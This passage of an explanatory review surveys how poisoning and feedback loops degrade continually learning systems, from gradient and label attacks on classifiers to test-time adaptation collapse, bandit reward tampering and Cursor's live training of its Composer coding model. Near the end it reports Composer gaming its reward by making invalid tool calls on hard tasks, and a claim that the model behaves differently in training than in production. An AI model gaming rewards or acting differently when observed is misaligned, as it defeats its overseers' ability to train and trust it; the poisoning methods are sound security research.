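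In an invented model with two parameters and a step size of 0.01, if g_test is (1, 2) and g_batch is (2, 1), their dot product is 4 and the loss falls by 0.04. An attacker who can change only this batch might reverse its gradient to (−2, −1), which would raise the loss by 0.04. But both gradients also depend on the current parameters, which earlier updates determine. If the attacker has used those updates to move the model to a state where g_test is (30, −10) and g_batch is (−8, 4), the product is −280 and the loss rises by 2.8 in one step. That would be enough to make a ten-class classifier unusable, since guessing at random gives a loss of about 2.3.

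Accuracy can stay the same during the preparation because it depends on the loss at the current parameters, while the damage depends on how steeply the loss changes around them. Pang and colleagues limited the length of each batch's gradient to 10, a common precaution that caps how far one update can move the parameters. The model still collapsed, because even a short step can raise the loss a lot where it is steep.

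The attacker has to know the model's exact parameters at every step, have a set of test images, be able to alter the training images throughout the preparation, and know which batch will come last. Someone who only uploads photos to a service can't do this. The 1,000 preparatory updates made up less than 5% of the model's total training, but the attacker may have to alter every image in them.

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model and send back their changes. Each participant receives the current model, so an attacker can get the parameters more easily. Pang and colleagues also simulated attacks in this setting, with an attacker who alters the changes that participants return. The operator sees only long lists of numbers from the participants, which are harder to inspect than images.

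An operator who tests every update before release would catch a model with 28% accuracy. Rolling back to the previous checkpoint may not solve the problem, because that checkpoint is the prepared model, which passes an accuracy test but may collapse again if it receives the same batch. The operator would have to go back more than 1,000 updates and could not tell from the accuracy record where to stop.

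A model can also collapse under a steady attack that gets slightly stronger. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analysed this in what physicists and learning theorists call a teacher-student setup. A "teacher" model stands for the real world and gives the correct answer to every input. A "student" model learns from these answers, and an attacker alters them on the way. The attacker has a target, in the simplest case the opposite of every correct answer, and mixes it into the labels:

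altered label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × target label

If the correct label is 1 and the target is −1, a = 0.3 changes the label to 0.4. Larger values of a push the student closer to the target, but each alteration carries a penalty, scaled by a parameter C. For a linear model that learns from very large batches, the attacker's best long-run choice is a = 1/(1 + C). The student's outputs then settle at (1 − 2a) times the correct ones.

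At a = 0.49 the outputs have shrunk to 2% of their proper size but still have the right sign, so a classifier that uses only the sign is right every time. At a = 0.51 all the signs are wrong and accuracy is zero. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero abruptly at C = 1. An operator who recorded only accuracy would have no warning, but one who also recorded the size of the outputs would see them shrink steadily towards zero.

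As with the drifting detector, the threshold here is one half. If an attacker reverses a random fraction v of the labels and leaves the others alone, the average label is (1 − 2v) times the correct one, so it changes sign when v passes one half. If the attacker can choose only the labels, correct data can outweigh wrong data up to that point. The attackers of SpamBayes could succeed with a far smaller share because they also chose the contents of the emails.

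Small batches help the attacker. Margiotta and colleagues calculated the effect of a greedy attack, which at each step considers only the result of the next update. With batches of a single example, the average student gets halfway to the target even when alterations are penalized three times as heavily (C = 3 instead of C = 1). This makes systems that update on every example as it arrives easier to attack. Accuracy also fluctuates more with small batches, so on average it declines gradually as the attack gets stronger instead of dropping all at once.

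The exact threshold applies only to linear models with random inputs. But Margiotta and colleagues found a sharp fall in accuracy near the predicted strength when a simple classifier learned to tell handwritten ones from sevens. They also attacked larger networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and report broadly similar results. All of these networks, like Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, are tiny compared with today's language models. These experiments don't show whether the loss around a much larger model has similarly steep places that an attacker could reach.

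### Forgetting

A neural network stores everything it learns in the same parameters, so training on new data can worsen its performance on older tasks. In severe cases, called catastrophic forgetting, the network loses an old skill almost entirely. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a home robot that learned the kitchen and then the garage may no longer recognise the kettle.

Developers of continual learning methods, which train a model on one task after another, try to prevent this. One common approach adds a penalty to the loss:

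total loss = loss on the new data + λ × sum over parameters of [importance × (change in the parameter)²]

A parameter's importance reflects how much the earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a well-known version of this approach. Another approach, replay, mixes stored or generated examples of the old tasks into the new training data.

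In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) tested whether an attacker could defeat both kinds of protection. Their models learned five tasks in sequence, and the attacker wanted them to forget the first. The attacker could not change the data for that task, so the poisoned examples went into the training data for the fourth and fifth tasks, making up 1%, 3% or 5% of it.

Liu and Ditzler compared two attacks. In label flipping, the attacker adds examples from the first task with wrong labels. In the second attack, the attacker makes small changes to images from the current task and keeps their correct labels. These changes are chosen so that training on the images moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled examples would. The second attack is clean-label poisoning, like the attack on SpamBayes.

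The table shows how accurately models that used generated replay performed the first task after learning all five. Two of the data sets contain handwritten digits, one contains house numbers from street photographs, and Split CIFAR-10 contains the ten classes of photographs that Pang and colleagues used.

| Data set | No attack | 1% mislabelled | 3% mislabelled | 3% PACOL images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
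| Rotated digits | 93.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% | 84.7% |
| Split digits | 87.1% | 22.9% | 8.9% | 68.0% |
| Split house numbers | 71.0% | 35.5% | 20.1% | 65.0% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 76.9% | 71.9% | 76.3% |

Crude label flipping did far more damage than the subtle attack, PACOL, in most tests, but PACOL was much harder to detect. In one test on digits, a simple filter for unusual examples, at its most generous setting, caught 98% of the mislabelled images and 8% of the PACOL images. Neither attack did much harm on the photographs, which are harder to learn than digits, so the large effects in other tests may be partly due to very easy data.

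The models kept their other skills. On the split digits with 3% mislabelled examples, accuracy stayed at 90% or more on each of the four later tasks. The average over all five tasks works out to about 78%, down from about 94%. A release check that tested only the newest task would have passed this model, which scored 98% on it. The system is useless to a user who needs only the first task but works as before for everyone else, so this is an integrity attack.

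Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, attacked all the earlier tasks at once, which is closer to an availability attack. They split image collections into 10 or 20 tasks and trained ResNet-18 on them in order, using five methods that penalise changes to important parameters. The attacker altered only the last task's images, kept their labels, and had no access to the earlier data. To find changes that would harm the old tasks, the attacker used the model to reconstruct rough substitutes for the old images, which worked about as well as the real ones. The attacker also didn't need to know which of the five methods the victim was using.

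A "reckless" attacker in their experiments cares only about forgetting. A "cautious" attacker also tries to keep the model good at the new task, in case the operator checks. Abbasi and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model had lost, on average, on each old task since it first learned that task. For EWC on a set of 100 image classes, with changes of up to 30% of the brightness range for each pixel, the results were:

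| Images of the last task | Loss on earlier tasks (percentage points) | Accuracy on the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.9 | 56.8% |
| Random noise | 14.6 | 58.0% |
| Cautious attack | 27.9 | 32.2% |
| Reckless attack | 34.4 | 22.5% |

The cautious attack is fairly easy to notice, because an operator who expected 57% on the new task would surely investigate a result of 32%. At a third of the permitted change, the attack lowered performance on the old tasks by 15 points and left the new one at 42.5%. Increasing λ, which keeps the model's parameters closer to their old values, weakened the attack only slightly and made the model worse overall.

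Even random noise, which nobody had designed to do harm, more than tripled the forgetting, while accuracy on the new task stayed normal. With one of the other methods, on a different set of images, random noise caused a loss of 25.5 points, more than the reckless attack did (21.6). A cheap or dirty camera could therefore cause some of the same damage as an attacker. The only sign would be that the robot had become worse in rooms it learned months ago, and the operator might have no reason to test those.

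The attacker in these experiments altered every image of the last task, which made up 5% to 10% of all the data the model had seen. Abbasi and colleagues found that damage grew with the proportion of altered images, and that smaller proportions could still cause forgetting. They did not test replay, which retrains the model on old examples and might recover some of the loss. Liu and Ditzler tested replay with examples generated by a second model, and it clearly didn't protect the digits.

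### How much the attacker has to know

Several of these attackers know more than a real one probably would. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the whole stream in advance. That assumption can make sense if someone stores a data set and later feeds it to a learner in a fixed order, but it makes less sense for a mail filter, because nobody knows what people will write tomorrow.

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats poisoning as a problem of optimal control, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer aircraft or chemical plants. Here the attacker steers the model. At each step the attacker sees the model and the next data point, and can replace that point with a different one. Each step adds a penalty that grows with the model's distance from the state the attacker wants and with the size of the change to the data point. The attacker tries to keep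 the total penalty low over time, with penalties in the distant future counting for less.

The attacker can't solve this problem exactly without knowing what data will come, but can watch the stream and estimate which kinds of data are common. Using that estimate, the attacker can plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first, and then plan again with the new information. Zhang and colleagues report that this method came close to the best possible attack in experiments on artificial and real data.

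They also proved a limit on what the attacker loses through ignorance. If ε measures the error in the estimate of the data, γ is the factor by which each further step into the future counts for less, and C_max is the highest possible cost of one step, then the extra cost is at most

γ × C_max × ε / (1 − γ)²

As the attacker sees more data, ε shrinks and the disadvantage disappears, so keeping the training data secret is weak protection if the attacker can observe similar data elsewhere. The guarantee is rather loose, however. For an attacker who plans far ahead, with γ = 0.99, the total cost of any strategy is at most 100 × C_max. The formula gives a lower figure only if ε is below about 0.01, so the guarantee is informative only when the attacker already has a very accurate estimate of the data. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the attacker's ignorance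 of future data doesn't protect the victim.

It is less clear whether an attacker has to plan. Zhang and colleagues found that a greedy method did poorly compared with planning, but Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy attacks could do about as well as attacks with full knowledge of the future. Their greedy attacker first runs simulations to decide how much weight to give to the model's next state, and this calibration probably explains much of the difference. The attacks also differed in that Margiotta and colleagues changed only the labels. If Margiotta and colleagues are right, an attacker needs much less computing power than the control approach suggests, and can keep up with a fast stream.

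Zhang and colleagues still assume that the attacker can see the model's parameters and intercept data on its way to the model. Liu and Ditzler tested an attacker who doesn't know the parameters or the type of network. This attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and uses it to prepare the poisoned images. Hiding the model made no real difference on the split digits, where accuracy on the first task fell to 65.5% with 3% poisoned images, compared with 68.0% when the attacker knew everything.

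Label flipping doesn't require the attacker to have any kind of model, so anyone who can submit an old example with a wrong label can attempt it. It was also the most damaging attack in most of Liu and Ditzler's tests.

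## When the model learns from its own outputs

The detector that checks request lengths can recover after an attacker leaves. The lengths of ordinary requests don't depend on the detector, so they pull its centre back as long as it accepts them. Some systems lack this independent correction. In test-time adaptation, a model has no labels and learns from its own predictions. A recommender receives clicks only on the items it shows. In both cases a mistake affects what the model learns next, so the damage can keep growing after the bad data stop, even if all the new data are clean.

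### From rising confidence to a single answer

Many methods of test-time adaptation build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced. Tent changes a model after each batch of inputs so that its predictions become more confident. It does this by reducing the entropy of the predictions:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model assigns to the n possible answers. With three possible answers, H is about 1.10 when the model assigns them equal probabilities and 0 when it assigns one of them a probability of 1.

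Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions tend to be correct more often, so confidence can partly replace the missing labels. For each batch, Tent recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal values. It then takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. Tent takes this step after the model has answered, so it affects only later batches.

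The method often works. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with added noise, blur, fog and similar defects, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a model that only recomputed the averages and spreads. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Wang and colleagues saw a danger in their objective, because a model can reduce the entropy of a single prediction to zero by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely. To prevent this, they adapted the model on whole batches, using parameters that all the images share. But shared parameters also allow the model to give every image the same answer.

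Suppose a model sorts wildlife camera photos into cats, dogs and foxes. In fog, it gives a cat photo a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.2 for each of the others. It gives a dog photo 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.2 for fox, and a fox photo 0.5 for fox, 0.3 for cat and 0.2 for dog. Its top choice is correct for all three photos, but its probabilities lean slightly towards cat. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose adaptation can change only one number, an offset added to the cat score of every photo. An offset of *a* multiplies the odds of "cat" by *e^a*.

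| Cat offset | Dog photo: probability of cat | Dog photo: probability of dog | Average entropy of the three photos | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1 of 3 |

Entropy falls all the way down the table, while the model goes from perfect accuracy to labeling everything a cat. An operator who tracked only confidence would think the adaptation was going well.

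The model raises the offset because doing so lowers the total entropy. As the offset rises, the entropy H of one photo changes at the rate −p(ln p + H), where p is that photo's probability of "cat". At an offset of 0, the rate is −0.26 for the cat photo and +0.05 for each of the other two, for a total of −0.16. Above an offset of about 0.25, the model still labels the dog and fox photos correctly at first, but they also push the offset up, so every clean photo makes the problem worse.

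If the model did not favor any class, and gave each photo 0.6 for the right class and 0.2 for each of the others, the three pushes would cancel. But this balance is unstable. In this toy model, a small bias in either direction would grow, so an attacker, or a foggy week with many cats, would only have to introduce a small bias.

Tent adjusts scales and shifts inside the network instead of the final scores, so a real model has many more ways to change. For example, it may become more certain of the right answer for each photo, which also lowers the entropy. Without labels, the objective can't distinguish this from any other change that lowers the entropy by the same amount.

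### Collapse without an attacker

Short tests can miss this failure. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million ImageNet photographs. Each photo had two defects, and over the stream one slowly got worse while the other faded, as when fog turns into rain. They counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same model left frozen. This is a sensible test of usability, since the operator could get the frozen model's accuracy without adapting the model at all.

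The table gives the average accuracy of a common image classifier, ResNet-50, at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed averages and spreads only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA learns only from predictions that are fairly confident and differ from the model's usual output. EATA adds a penalty for moving important parameters away from their original values, like the penalties against forgetting in the previous section. On an older benchmark a tenth as long, ETA reached 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, and showed no sign of trouble. An operator who relied on that test would have deployed a model that later got 99 out of 100 medium-difficulty photos wrong.

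The method that only recomputes averages and spreads, from scratch for each batch, never performed worse than the frozen model. Tent does the same recomputation but also keeps its parameter changes from one batch to the next. This difference is good evidence that the accumulated changes cause the collapse.

RDumb is ETA with the original parameters restored every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The resets do little harm because ETA learns quickly. On new defects, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval made little difference in a separate test, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 updates, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

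EATA's penalty also prevented collapse in ResNet-50, but not in every network. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, EATA's accuracy on the medium stream was 38.5%, below the frozen model's 42.0%. CoTTA, which resets 0.1% of the parameters to their original values at every update, collapsed on all three streams.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset because the model has to adapt again from the beginning. It also finds long-run decline under other kinds of change, including those in ImageNet-R and DomainNet, so this decline isn't specific to artificial noise. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) adds that resets at fixed intervals can come too early or too late unless conditions also change at regular intervals. It proposes resetting only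 when the model is at risk of collapse, starting with the layers closest to the output.

Conditions in real use also tend to recur, as when a surveillance camera records dusk every evening. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) showed models the same sequence of corrupted images 20 times. Images of the same class tended to arrive together, as they would in front of a camera.

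On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a frozen model had an error rate of 43.5%. RoTTA, a method designed for streams of this kind, started at 24.6%, exceeded the frozen model's error rate on the seventh visit and reached 70.3% by the end of its 20 visits. By then it labeled almost every animal a deer and labeled vehicles as airplanes. On ImageNet-C, another method, TRIBE, had a lower error rate than the frozen model's 82.0% for ten visits. Its error rate then rose from 79.8% on the tenth visit to 85.0%, 96.5% and 99.4% on the next three.

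Hoang and colleagues define collapse as the point after which a model never again predicts some classes that still occur. They consider it irrecoverable without a reset. To find the cause, they simulated a simple classifier with two overlapping groups of numbers, one centred at 0 and the other at 2. The classifier labels each new number by the nearer group, then moves that group's centre towards the number. It stayed accurate when left alone, but when they flipped 10% of its correct "upper group" labels at each step, the two groups merged and the classifier put every number in the lower one.

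In the analysis by Hoang and colleagues, collapse requires the error rate to keep rising until the lower group has absorbed everything. If the error rate stayed at 10%, meaning that 10% of the numbers the classifier assigns to the lower group really belong to the upper one, the lower centre would move to about 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and stop there. But a centre at 0.2 attracts more numbers from the upper group, which raises the error rate and moves the centre again.

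Their own method, PeTTA, measures how far the model's internal values have moved from those of the original. The further they move, the smaller PeTTA makes the updates and the harder it pulls the model back toward the original. Its average error rate over the 20 visits was 22.8% on the CIFAR-10 images and 60.5% on ImageNet-C. The researchers don't claim that PeTTA can rule out collapse.

### Poisoning a model that adapts

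If ordinary images can cause collapse, an attacker should be able to cause it faster. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) carried out the first such attack they knew of. They put malicious images into batches of 200 and measured how often the model misclassified the other, unaltered images. With 20 malicious images per batch, the error rate on ImageNet-C rose from 45.5% to 75.0% for Tent and from 47.8% to 79.0% for the method that only recomputes averages and spreads.

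That second method keeps nothing from earlier batches, so the damage must come from the current batch. Suppose an internal value averages 0 over ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 1. If 10 of the 200 images in the batch have a value of 20, the batch average becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 4.5. An ordinary image's value of 2, which would otherwise stand out, is then normalised to only 0.22, so the later layers can hardly detect the feature.

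This harm ends when a batch without malicious images arrives, at least for the method with no memory. The attackers also had unusual access, since they knew the model's current parameters and could see the other users' images before choosing their own. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example of someone with this access. The experiment shows that one user's input can spoil another user's answers, but it provides little evidence about lasting damage.

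Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, tested an attacker with much less access to the model. This attacker knows the model's original parameters, as anyone could if the operator started from a public model, but not the current ones. The attacker sees only the model's answers to their own images and has to send poisoned images while other people are using the system. To keep up with the changing model, the attacker trains a copy to imitate its answers. Against Tent, poisoned images made with the copy worked as well as those made with the real parameters.

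Su and colleagues designed two kinds of poisoned image. One leaves the model as unsure as possible while ruling out the correct class, causing large updates in wrong directions. The other makes the model confident in a wrong class, and spreads the wrong answers over all classes to get past methods that discount repetitive predictions. In both, the attacker keeps the model's internal values for the poisoned images close to those for ordinary images, so that the harm carries over to other people's inputs.

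The table gives error rates on other users' images, which are corrupted CIFAR-10 photos. The frozen model's error rate on these photos was 43.8%. The middle column shows results for the attack by Wu and colleagues, adapted to the new limits.

| Method | No attack | Earlier attack under the limits | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
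| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues found that attacks do much less damage under realistic limits, and they conclude that previous work probably overstated the danger. Their attacks still made Tent useless and brought EATA down to about the level of the frozen model, but they barely affected CoTTA and ROID. Both of these methods update a slow running average of the parameters, so no single batch moves them far. Similar precautions also protected Tent-like learning. Under the attack that hurt plain Tent more, the error rate fell from 73.9% to 19.8% when the model skipped uncertain images, compared several altered versions of each image and kept a running average.

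The harm from an attack also depends on how well the model would perform without adaptation. On ImageNet-C, the strongest attack raised Tent's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the frozen model's 82.1%. On a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, Tent's error rate was 60.3% with no attacker, already worse than the frozen model's 46.2%, and the attack raised it to 92.1%.

These figures come from streams that mix poison with ordinary images, so they don't directly show whether a model recovers afterwards. Two other results suggest that it often won't. When Su and colleagues concentrated the poison in a short period instead of spreading it out, Tent's error rate was slightly higher, at 74.9%. It would probably have been much lower if the model had recovered soon after the burst. Su and colleagues also describe an earlier attack by Tianshuo Cong and colleagues, which degraded a model that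 received all the poison first and then adapted to clean images. Su and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic, because the attacker would need the system to themselves before anyone else used it.

Attackers with a narrower aim have to avoid such general damage. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) criticises earlier attacks as easy to notice and proposes an integrity attack meant to make the model fail only on inputs that carry a trigger.

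### Systems that choose what they observe

A news site choosing between two articles learns how readers respond to an article only by showing it. This is a bandit problem, and many recommenders and ad selectors solve a version of it. The learner records the average reward of each option, such as the fraction of readers who click. It usually picks the option with the best record (exploitation) and occasionally tries another (exploration). An attacker who makes a good option look bad therefore also reduces how often the learner tries it.

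In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) calculated how much an attacker must alter rewards before they reach the learner to steer it toward a bad option. The attacker leaves the rewards for that target option alone. Whenever the learner tries another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's. The learner then exploits the target, so the attacker has to act only when the learner explores.

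In one of their versions, there are two options and the learner explores with a probability of 1/t in round t, choosing an option at random. The expected number of times it explores the better option in T rounds is

½ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ ½ × (ln T + 0.58)

This comes to about 5 alterations in 10,000 rounds and about 8 in 10 million. The size of each alteration depends mainly on how much better the other option really is, so their total size is roughly proportional to that gap multiplied by ln T.

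Their simulations match this. With an attacker, the learner chose the bad option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without one. They also attacked a learner that uses upper confidence bounds (UCB), which gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. It chose the bad option in all but two of 10 million rounds, but only 156 times without an attack. Most of the tampering came near the beginning, when the attacker lowered the better option's average enough to keep the learner away from it for a long time.

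Raising the target's own rewards would take much more tampering, because the learner would keep choosing the target and the attacker would have to raise the reward every time. A seller who buys fake clicks for a kettle would have to keep buying them, but a seller who could erase a few clicks on everyone else's kettles would need to do it only rarely.

Erasing clicks requires access to the reward data, which an ordinary visitor doesn't have, so the result applies more to a compromised or faulty logging system than to outsiders with fake accounts. Jun and colleagues suggest that an attack could happen where the system matches rewards to choices or sends them to the part that updates the learner. They assume that the attacker can lower a reward by any amount, whereas a click can only be changed to a non-click. Whether the attack causes a loss of availability depends on the target. A site that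 shows every reader the same worthless article is no longer useful as a recommender, even though its pages load normally.

Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) later reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack a UCB learner over T rounds to the order of √(ln T). *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extended reward poisoning to learners designed for rewards that an adversary may choose. Such a learner still treats every reward it sees as real and tries to perform well on those rewards.

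### Capture and ordinary noise

Noisy rewards can also mislead a learner for a while. For example, a good article may by chance get no clicks from its first ten readers. But noise is as likely to help an option as to hurt it, so the average rewards approach their true values as the learner keeps trying each option. An attacker can prevent this by lowering the reward whenever the learner tries a rival to the option the attacker is promoting, because extra trials then add more false data.

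After the attacker leaves, recovery depends on how often the learner still explores. Jun and colleagues kept their attacker active throughout, so they didn't test this, but their set-up allows an estimate. Their attack keeps the better option only slightly behind the target, so a few honest rewards would probably put it back in front, but the learner rarely tries it. If the attack stops at round 10,000, the expected number of further trials of the better option by round T is ½ × ln(T/10,000). That reaches 1 only at about round 74,000, so the site might show the bad article to 64,000 more readers before it tries the good one again.

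If the learner instead explored in 1% of rounds forever, it would try the better option about 50 times in the next 10,000 rounds, and would probably recover within the first few hundred or thousand. The amount of tampering the attacker needs would also grow in proportion to time instead of its logarithm. But half of the exploratory rounds, or 0.5% of all rounds, would go to the worse option even when nobody is attacking.

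Some learners are designed to limit the harm. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who changes which option the system carries out. They found that this attacker can also steer a UCB learner toward a chosen option, using an amount of manipulation that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. They then designed a learner whose total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, grows no faster than ln T or the total size of the attack, whichever is larger, so a small attack causes only a small loss. But the operator has to set an upper limit on the size of the attack in advance, and in practice would have to guess it.

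### When the loop heals itself

As a rough rule for both kinds of system, once the bad data stop, each update on clean data multiplies the remaining damage by a factor g. After n updates, the damage is g^n times what it was. The request-length detector with a step size of 0.01 has a g of 0.99, so its damage fades. With a g of 1.01, the damage would be 2.7 times as large after 100 updates and 145 times as large after 500, unless it reached a limit first, such as the model giving the same answer for every input.

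Feedback that doesn't depend on the model's own predictions keeps g below 1. A spam filter recovers if its users keep correcting mistakes in both the inbox and the junk folder, but more slowly if they rarely open the junk folder. In Tent, the model's predictions are the only feedback, and g can exceed 1 even on clean data. A language model that updates on its own text during a conversation faces a similar risk.

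The value of g can also change with the amount of damage. The detector's g stays at 0.99 only while the detector still accepts ordinary requests. RoTTA improved over its first three visits to ImageNet-C, then began to decline. A system may therefore recover from many small disturbances and then fail to recover from a slightly larger one, so past recoveries are weak evidence that it will recover from the next.

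Penalties for moving away from the original model lower g, but EATA's collapse with a vision transformer shows that they may not lower it enough. A reset removes the damage whatever the value of g, as long as the operator restores parameters from before the damage began. It does not change g, so the same decline can start again with the next batch. The interval between resets has to be shorter than the time the model takes to collapse, and an attacker who is still sending data can shorten that time.

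## Language models trained on user interactions

A language model that trains on its conversations gets feedback from its users, so they can correct it, unlike a model that adapts without labels. But users can rate only the answers they receive, and the operator has to convert their ratings and reactions into rewards. Most of the publicly known problems with such models come from that conversion.

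Many language models in service are not updated after training, as Metales and Grabenheinrich note in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026). Behdin and colleagues say the same of most deployed systems that use reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. Other services keep learning after release, in ways that people often confuse.

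### Shared updates, session updates and stored notes

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses "continual learning" to mean storing memories, letting an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) revise its own instructions, or changing the model's parameters. The type a system uses determines whom bad data harms and how the operator can remove it.

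| What changes | Who gets the changed answers | How the change ends |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | Everyone who uses the model after the next release | More training, or a rollback |
| An adapter kept for one session | The person in that session | The session closes |
| Stored notes | Anyone whose questions bring up the notes | Somebody deletes or corrects them |

With shared updates, the operator trains a single model that serves all users, so a programmer who rejects a suggestion on Monday can slightly change what a user at another company gets on Tuesday.

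With session updates, the shared parameters stay fixed and each conversation gets a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The service trains the adapter on what the user types and discards it when the conversation ends. An attacker can therefore ruin only their own session, but an innocent user could also ruin theirs by pasting in a long, garbled document. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that chat input alone can weaken a model's safeguards through such updates.

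Storing notes does not change the model's parameters. The service saves a line such as "this customer uses metric units" and adds it to the model's input when it seems relevant. Metales and Grabenheinrich point out that a poisoned document store misleads a model much as poisoned training data would, but the false claim never becomes part of the model. If the notes belong to one user, only that user gets wrong answers, but if a whole company shares them, everyone there may get them.

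An operator can also combine these arrangements. If it later trains the shared parameters on conversations distorted by a bad note or a damaged session, the distortion can reach every user.

### How Cursor trains its coding model on live use

The fullest public account of continually training a language model on live user interactions comes from Cursor, which also updates its autocomplete model every couple of hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer reads a user's files, runs commands and edits code. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the method's announcement to March 2026.

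Composer also trains in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the model a coding task in a simulated session, letting it try several solutions, and changing its parameters according to their quality. But a person is much harder to simulate than a computer, which is why Jackson and colleagues wanted feedback from real users. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can also sometimes detect whether its environment is real, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

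In each live cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all the parameters. Before release, it runs the new checkpoint through several sets of tests, including CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, it deploys the checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours.

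The short cycle also makes the training data more useful. Users react to the answers of a particular checkpoint, and after five hours the model in training is still the same or almost the same as that checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, they find the rewards noisy and need large batches to make progress.

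Jackson and colleagues report gains for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell 10.3%. They don't give the number of users or a margin of error, and nobody outside the company has checked the figures. The gains in quality are modest, but Cursor evidently thinks they are worth the effort. In a later announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company says it still uses real interactions as rewards and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day.

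Cursor is probably not the only company that trains models on user interactions. According to Inc. Russia, an 18-person start-up called Trajectory sells a platform that collects data on how well a customer's model performs in use and retrains the model automatically. Its customers include Nvidia and Harvey, which uses the platform for contract analysis. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Elon Musk said xAI upgrades its Grok model every week and asked users for feedback. This is weak evidence that Grok learns from its users, since a company can read feedback without training on it.

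Large batches give Cursor some protection against individual users. If one cycle covers 2 billion tokens and an average interaction takes 20,000, the batch holds 100,000 interactions, and an attacker who wanted 1% of the stream would need 1,000 of them every five hours. The protection weakens as the stream shrinks. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. In a company that produced 2,000 interactions per cycle, 20 would make up 1%.

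A mistake in the reward rule gets no such dilution, because the operator applies the rule to every interaction.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor's Composer model calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid calls from training. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since those calls never brought a negative reward.

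A hypothetical reward scale, with +1 for a completed task and −1 for a failed one, shows why this increased Composer's reward. If Composer completes a task 90% of the time, a valid attempt earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. At a 20% completion rate, it earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

| Choice | Easy task (90% success) | Hard task (20% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attempt | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Broken call, example dropped | 0 | 0 |
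| Broken call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

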